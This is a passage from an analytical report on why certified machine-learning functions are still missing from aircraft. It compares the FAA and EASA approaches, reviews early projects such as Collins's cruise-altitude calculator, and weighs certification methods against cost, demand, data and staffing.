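Approving a learned function should produce a certificate or similar document, an assurance level and an agreed means of compliance. None of these projects produced them. In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

Collins Aerospace may since have come closest. At a business-aviation conference in 2025, Kyle Ford of Collins described the company's first certifiable machine-learning component, which calculates the best cruising altitude. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes him as saying that after more than a year of work with the FAA, "we proved it could be done". The function was not new, and Collins chose it to test the route to certification. The company freezes such networks before they enter service.

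Ford could have meant that the FAA approved the product or only that it accepted the method. Evans does not mention a certificate, a DAL or a means of compliance. The DAL was probably low, because a poor choice of altitude would mostly waste fuel as long as the crew and air traffic controllers still decided whether to use it.

Other companies' accounts describe development work, not approvals. Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, uses machine learning in its autonomy software for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. In a demonstration, one of its aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. Daedalean had partnered with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne by 2021 to bring its products to market.

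None of these accounts describes a learned function that was approved at any assurance level. One may still exist, because the FAA settles new methods one project at a time and the approval of a minor function could attract little public notice.

### What experience at low criticality can transfer

The FAA wants companies to begin with functions like the cruise-altitude calculator and work up to more critical ones. A good record with the early functions may support the safety case for later ones, but how strongly depends on what the record measures.

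Luettig and colleagues studied a trial system called ADIMA, which identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's shared computers from their electrical behaviour. One network rejects unfamiliar devices, and another classifies the familiar ones. Cabin lighting would use this learned function at a low assurance level (DAL D), and emergency lighting would use it at the highest (DAL A). If ADIMA detects no lights, the cabin version has no effect on safety because the emergency lights are still bright enough, but the same failure in the emergency version is hazardous. The researchers applied EASA's guidance and the Overarching Properties to ADIMA. They met key EASA objectives, found that many others did not apply because those concern how people work with AI, and uncovered several defeaters.

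Years of service in cabins would show how often ADIMA mistakes one light for another. That error rate could also apply to emergency lighting if the lights and wiring were similar. But the emergency version also needs redundant parts of different designs, so that a single cause doesn't disable several at once. Service with a cabin version that lacks these parts would provide no evidence that they work.

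A record at low criticality may also miss errors, because nobody has to respond to them. If 200 private aircraft carried the runway detector as an advisory display and each made 300 landings a year, they would make 300,000 landings in five years. With no errors, that would be enough to support the daylight limit of one error in 100,000. But a pilot who can see the runway may not look at the display. If pilots noticed and reported only one error in ten, five years without a report would support a limit of only one in 10,000. The maker could record every approach and check it afterwards, but would need a more accurate reference than the GPS in Daedalean's trial. Private pilots also tend to avoid landing in fog, so the record would contain almost none of the landings that matter for DAL A.

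Updating a trained model would complicate such records further, because each update would leave the maker with fewer flights by the version it wanted approved. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby, a member of the panel Evans describes, would like regulators and industry to agree on a way to update models periodically without full recertification.

Lessons from a trial project's failures are easier to apply to other systems than lessons from its successes. Daedalean's system mistook a river with two bridges for a runway at a moment when the mistake was harmless. The maker of an airliner's system can now look for similar rivers near its airports and test for the same error. One such event disproves the claim that a network never makes this mistake, while thousands of uneventful flights only put an upper bound on how often it might.

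Engineers and regulators can also apply what they learn in trial projects to later ones. Engineers learn to write labelling instructions and to confirm that each aircraft carries the right network, and regulators learn which questions to ask. Luettig and colleagues suggest testing assurance methods on complex functions of low criticality, although they note that a company also has to consider whether such a function is worth the cost of certification.

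The absence of accidents in a low-criticality function is weak evidence that an assurance method works. Collins could develop its altitude calculator with a worthless method and never cause an accident. To test the method, the company would have to predict the function's error rate before it enters service and then count the errors. If it predicted one bad altitude in 1,000 flights and airlines recorded one in 50, the method would have failed, even though nobody had been in danger. If such predictions proved accurate for several different functions, a regulator would have some reason to believe the next one, but only for error rates high enough to measure from airline records.

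## Is the missing method the main obstacle to airborne AI?

Collins and the FAA agreed on a method for the cruise-altitude calculator. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a DAL D function that only advises the pilot. Collins sent the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA recorded the agreed means of compliance in an approved issue paper, which settles the method but does not approve a product. The issue paper covers equipment under several FAA technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

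The FAA's statement that the industry "lacks a method" is no longer true of all learned functions. It still holds for severe failure conditions, and applicants still have no published method before they start a project. But the missing method may not be the main obstacle to AI in aircraft, because a technology can also lack customers.

### The FAA's case

In 2022 the Research, Engineering, and Development Advisory Committee, an outside group that advises the FAA, asked the agency for an AI roadmap. The committee's subcommittee on aircraft safety found industry "reluctant to introduce AI/ML technologies into new products" because of uncertainty about certification, according to *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (2023), by Trung Pham, the agency's chief scientific adviser on machine learning.

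The subcommittee wanted to know in what order the FAA would publish guidance on systems of different criticality, on different kinds of training data, and on updating models in approved systems. It dismissed other regulators' roadmaps as vague and of no use to companies' business models. EASA had published its first roadmap in 2020. Pham answered that coming second let the FAA learn from whoever went first, and compared this to Apple's iPod, which followed an earlier music player.

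Pham's schedule ended in October 2023, but the FAA did not release the roadmap until July 2024. According to The Air Current, it did so "quietly" at a meeting of specialists. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) dates the official release to August.

The subcommittee's finding is limited evidence because the subcommittee does not report how many companies were reluctant or how many products they held back, and companies have an interest in blaming delays on the regulator. In the roadmap, the FAA accepts a milder form of the complaint. It says that agreeing on methods project by project leaves room for innovation, but that uncertainty about which methods it will accept is a barrier to market adoption. It does not rank this barrier against others.

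The FAA based its plan on seven principles, which would affect the runway detector's maker as follows.

| Principle | Consequence for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Work within the existing aviation system | The maker starts from the ordinary rules and safety assessment |
| Focus on safety | The FAA considers whether the detector could cause harm and leaves wider social effects to others |
| Avoid personification | The maker answers for a misplaced runway |
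| Separate learned from learning AI | A frozen network comes first, and one that adapts in service has to wait for more research |
| Take an incremental approach | Early projects shape the later guidance |
| Use the safety continuum | A drone or an advisory display comes before an airliner in fog |
| Use industry consensus standards | The maker can follow ARP6983/ED-324 if the FAA recognises it |

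The FAA says that a single guideline naming one type of evidence for all AI might not be feasible or appropriate. Instead it wants to study three uses: replacing a slow calculation, recognising features in an image, and perceiving the surroundings. Collins's calculator belongs to the first group. A method that works for it would do little to assure the detector, because there is no equation to check the detector against.

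In the roadmap, the FAA also forecast that methods for learned AI of high criticality, agreed with other regulators, "might be possible in three to five years with focused and deliberate research", or between July 2027 and July 2029, counting from July 2024. For learning AI, it expected research to remain at an early stage for more than three years.

### Planned guidance and what the FAA has issued

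The FAA gave dates for some of the documents that would turn its plan into policy. The last column gives their status in the FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), a guide for applicants to recurring certification questions.

| Document | Planned date | Position on 30 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft policy statement telling applicants to disclose AI early | Late 2024 | The list cites none but asks for the same early contact |
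| Draft policy memo on points to discuss with applicants | Late 2024 | The list cites none |
| Certification position papers with stable policy for particular uses | Early 2026 | The list cites none for AI |
| Advisory circulars | No date | The list cites none for AI |

The list has 172 entries. According to the one on AI, applicants should contact a specialist unit and may need an issue paper. The entry is labeled "Emerging Technology/Issue", which the FAA defines as "No standards or guidance in place yet".

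This is fairly strong evidence that the FAA had missed its dates, because the list lets applicants use drafts and position papers on other subjects, such as a draft circular on satellite-guided automatic landing and a position paper on building critical systems from dissimilar parts. If a usable draft on AI had existed, the entry would probably have mentioned it.

The position may have changed since March. The FAA last updated its *Aircraft Certification Product Issues Lists* on 30 September 2026. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page had no drafts on any subject on 28 September, but the FAA could have issued a policy on AI between April and September, or shown a draft privately to applicants.

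The FAA's plan is one cause of the delay. The agency wants to write position papers by generalising from several project-specific issue papers, so it needs companies to apply first, but many would rather wait for the guidance. A small number of applications is therefore poor evidence that companies don't want to use AI.

Case-by-case negotiation can't be the whole obstacle, though. According to the same list, an airliner with a composite fuselage still needs special conditions on surviving a crash and an issue paper on how to show compliance, yet Boeing and Airbus have been delivering such airliners for more than a decade.

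Engineers knew what to measure on a composite fuselage. They could compare the forces on the occupants in a crash, and the space left around them, with those in a similar metal aircraft, and the special conditions require the new fuselage to do at least as well. For a neural network that lands an aircraft in fog, nobody has agreed on which measurement to put in the issue paper. Engineers lack the knowledge to choose one, and a published policy could not supply it by itself.

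The forecast of three to five years now looks optimistic. If EUROCAE and SAE publish their standard in December 2026 and the FAA takes nineteen months to recognise it, as it did with DO-178C, recognition would come in July 2028, four years after the roadmap. Even then, the standard would not cover levels above DAL C. The FAA might accept a method for one severe function sooner through an issue paper, but its forecast was for methods that other regulators would share.

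### The European route through legislation

EASA has to make its aviation rules fit the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general law on AI. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, but most of it does not apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component.

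Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so it leaves room to decide, for example, what human oversight can mean when a collision-avoidance system has to act within seconds.

EASA took its first step in November 2025 with a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and proposed means of compliance. A second proposal is due to adapt them to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic services. As Ryan reported, EASA had not responded to comments on the first proposal by September 2026, although it had proposed the third issue of its concept paper in June. Its technical guidance is therefore further along than its binding rules.

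Both regulators depend on the same standard, ED-324, which is late. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that it would not be ready in time to support this rulemaking.

Europe offers a rough test of whether published guidance would remove the obstacle, because EASA released its first concept paper in 2021, three years before the FAA's roadmap. Luettig and colleagues found no AI components on commercial aircraft in late 2024, which suggests that guidance alone was not enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025.

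The test is imperfect. The concept papers were not binding, EASA would not initially accept learned parts at DAL A or B, and aircraft programmes take years. A manufacturer that sells worldwide also needs the FAA's agreement. Still, the experience suggests that a regulator can describe in detail what it expects even when companies lack an affordable way to provide it.

### Where the two regulators differ

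#### Ethics

Pham told an advisory committee that the FAA "only has authority to regulate Safety". The agency's roadmap excludes the social effects of AI, but bias still matters to the FAA when it makes equipment work badly. The FAA's example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

A good average could hide many missed emergencies in one group, just as it could hide the runway detector's poor performance at one airport. The maker would therefore have to correct the difference between groups on safety grounds.

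EASA also asks applicants for an ethics assessment covering subjects such as privacy and the loss of human skills. It surveyed 231 aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI. Their average rating for comfort, trust and acceptance was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and two-thirds rejected at least one use.

The second result is weaker evidence of hostility than it first appears. If each respondent had a 13% chance of rejecting each of the eight uses, independently of their answers on the other uses, about 67% would reject at least one. People who choose to answer a survey on AI ethics may also differ from their colleagues, and opinions about an imagined system may change once people have worked with a real one. The survey suggests that some staff might resist a system that regulators had approved, but it does not measure how often such resistance has stopped a project.

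#### Levels of automation

EASA sorts AI applications by people's role. Level 1 applications assist people, level 2 is "human-AI teaming" and level 3 is advanced automation. In its 2025 framework, the FAA instead sorts individual tasks into four categories, whether or not the automation uses AI. The FAA considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term to be useful, because tasks on one aircraft may be automated to different degrees.

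| Use of the runway detector | FAA category | Probable EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| It marks the runway on a display and the pilot lands | Assistive | 1 |
| It steers by day while the pilot watches and can take over | Supervised | 2 |
| It lands in fog without supervision, but the pilot can land in clear weather | Alternative | 3 |
| It lands a freighter that no pilot is able to steer | Autonomous | 3 |

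The FAA rejects words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they may mislead pilots about what the equipment can do. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, since under either scheme the maker has to explain who would notice a wrong position and what that person could do about it.

The order in which new uses become acceptable may matter more. The FAA wants to start with functions whose failure would have minor consequences. EASA also limits severity, but it wrote its early guidance for its AI levels 1 and 2, where a person remains involved. A function that runs unattended but could do little harm if it failed would fit the FAA's order better than EASA's.

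#### Projects and general rules

The FAA and EASA both settle early applications case by case, the FAA through issue papers and EASA through special conditions and similar documents based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the American approach as applications first and the European one as standards first.

The detector's maker starts its discussions with EASA from a published set of objectives for data and learning, but with the FAA it starts from its own proposal. The FAA is also likely to ask more about the finished network than about the records of its training. To sell in both markets, the maker may therefore have to prepare two overlapping sets of evidence.

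### Whether AI should meet stricter requirements

In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, opposes higher safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems "with the same risk profile". It wants regulators to assess the whole system rather than the model, and to write new rules only where they find gaps.

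There is a good argument for holding AI and conventional systems to the same safety target. If a valve and a neural network each cause one crash in ten million hours, passengers have no reason to prefer the valve. A rule that demanded ten times the safety from AI could also keep a less safe conventional system in service.

Systems with the same safety target can still need different evidence. Suppose a conventional system and a learned one each have an estimated rate of one hazardous failure in ten million hours. The assessor is 99.9% confident in the argument for the conventional system and 99% confident in the argument for the learned one. If either argument is wrong, that system's true rate is one in 100,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula then gives an overall risk of about one failure in nine million hours for the conventional system and one in five million for the learned one.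 To match the conventional system's overall risk, the maker of the learned system would need stronger evidence or a lower estimated failure rate.

The association's position is compatible with this if "requirements" means the permitted risk. If it means the amount of evidence, the position depends on the usual evidence being available, and much of it is not available for neural networks. EASA's initial exclusion of DAL A and B goes further than the calculation justifies, because it rules out applications however good their evidence is. EASA could reply that nobody yet knows how to recognise good evidence at those levels, and that it will revisit the limit.

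Assessing the system instead of the model works well when a monitor and a safe backup can contain the model's mistakes. Otherwise the regulator has to examine the model.

The Aerospace Industries Association itself gives a further reason to ask for more. *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024), from its cybersecurity subcommittee, warns that work on AI standards covers unintentional errors but ignores deliberate attacks, and calls for the first issue of the standards to include protection against them. An attacker might, for example, paint a pattern near a runway that makes the network misjudge the runway's position. Conventional equipment must already resist attacks, such as false signals sent to a radio receiver, but networks can be attacked in new ways. This looks like a genuine gap of the kind the association has in mind.

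The association also warns that if a regulator moves too quickly on its own, its rules could be impossible to harmonise later. In 2022, by contrast, the FAA's advisers wanted detailed guidance as fast as possible. A company can want both early certainty and light requirements without contradiction. But it may fear an expensive method, or two incompatible ones, as much as having no method at all.

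### Cost, data and computing hardware

If both regulators accepted a workable method for the runway detector tomorrow, any obstacle that remained would be separate from the assurance problem.

Cost is partly a separate obstacle from the missing method. Suppose a project would cost its maker $30 million and earn $100 million in sales if regulators approved it. With a 90% chance of approval, the expected profit is $60 million. With a 25% chance, the expected loss is $5 million, and the maker's directors would reject the project as a poor investment, although the only real difficulty was uncertainty about approval. If sales would bring in only $25 million, the project would lose money even if approval were certain.

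Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that if the FAA and EASA fail to agree on a common process, duplicated certification would raise costs so much that companies would probably give up on machine learning. They give no figures, and all three work for manufacturers that would bear the cost. Their reasoning is plausible, especially for small products. They suggest joint trial projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which the two agencies accept each other's findings. The FAA has said it wants mutual acceptance of design approvals.

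Data poses both an engineering problem and an assurance problem. The maker would need enough images of fog, snow and unusual runways to train a good network even if no regulator existed. It must also know when the collection is complete enough to support a safety claim. EASA's MLEAP project looked for a criterion for this and ended up relying on expert judgement. Most of the 300,000 clean landings in the daylight calculation would also be used to prove the detector's reliability rather than improve it.

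The problem of computing hardware can be divided in the same way. Aircraft computers have less power and cooling than the machines on which developers train networks, so a large network may not run fast enough. A better processor would solve that, with or without a new assurance method. But under EASA's guidance, a maker that changes the processor has to work out which parts of the earlier assessment to repeat.

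Sometimes the need for proof limits a network more than the processor does. The runway-alignment network was suitable for a verifier because its input images were tiny, but any modern flight computer could process larger ones.

### Pilots and regulators' staffing

Rules about pilots would mostly remain even if there were a method for assuring airborne AI. US airlines must fly with at least two pilots, so an approved detector would not let an airline remove one. The same restriction applies to hand-programmed automation.

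In its 2025 framework, the FAA admits that it has no method for deciding which knowledge and skills pilots would no longer need as automation takes over their tasks. This matters to companies developing electric air taxis, whose plans depend on automation reducing the pilot's workload. Pilots who rarely land by hand may also lose that skill, which they need when the automation is unavailable. Training pilots for many different designs costs more than training them for similar ones.

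The pilot's role becomes an assurance problem when the safety assessment relies on it, as it did for the 737 MAX and does for the daylight detector. The FAA's March 2026 list has an entry on assumptions about crews, which is not specific to AI. Under that entry, applicants may need an issue paper on how they document what they expect crews to recognise and do.

Regulators also need people who can assess a network. The FAA hired Pham in June 2022 and later hired several certification specialists with AI experience. It also planned training in 2025 for its staff and for manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It concedes that it cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience in this field.

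Hiring more staff would shorten the queue, but reviewers still wouldn't know how much evidence is enough. The lack of a method also means the FAA needs more staff. If ten applications each took two years of a specialist's time to negotiate from scratch, the FAA would need 20 specialist-years. A standard method that cut the time to six months per application would reduce the total to five.

Slow issue papers also affect aircraft without AI. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill to speed up the approval of aircraft such as electric air taxis. The text published by U.S. Congress would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process. In the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) version, the plan would also cover turning common issue-paper subjects into stable policy. Legislators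 evidently believe that novel aircraft wait too long even without AI, so the FAA's general pace probably accounts for part of the delay that AI developers experience.

### Demand where safety hardly matters

The FAA's advisers said in 2022 and 2023 that demand for AI was growing fast, and the FAA found in meetings with industry that designers wanted it mainly for complex algorithms and image processing. Companies may still choose a conventional method when it works well enough. For example, the industry standard for ACAS Xu kept its large tables even though researchers had compressed them into small networks. This example is ambiguous, since the standard's designers may have preferred tables partly because regulators could inspect them.

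Luettig and colleagues found no AI in passenger entertainment either, which is a clearer test of whether the missing method is the main obstacle. If the failure of an entertainment system has no safety effect, its software has no assurance objectives to meet. The missing method should therefore not keep AI out, and AI should have appeared there first.

Something else must have kept AI out of the cabin. Airlines rarely replace cabin equipment, passengers bring phones that already run AI, and even a harmless device must be shown not to catch fire or interfere with other equipment before it is approved. Luettig and colleagues say that safety concerns have prevented the widespread adoption of AI in commercial aviation, but that explanation fits a landing system much better than a system that recommends films.

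For functions whose failure would have little or no effect on safety, cost and demand are probably the larger obstacles. Collins has shown that a company willing to pay for the work can agree on a method at DAL D. But no amount of money or demand would get the detector approved at DAL A for landing in fog, because neither regulator has an accepted way to judge it.

Between these extremes, at DAL C, the accounts of regulators and industry are not enough to determine which obstacle matters most. Better evidence would come from records, made at the time, of why and at what point companies dropped projects they had considered. If most projects ended before the company had spoken to a regulator, that would suggest weak demand, unless the companies had stayed away because they expected a refusal. Companies seldom publish such records, and an advisory committee hears mainly from companies that still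 hope to sell a product.
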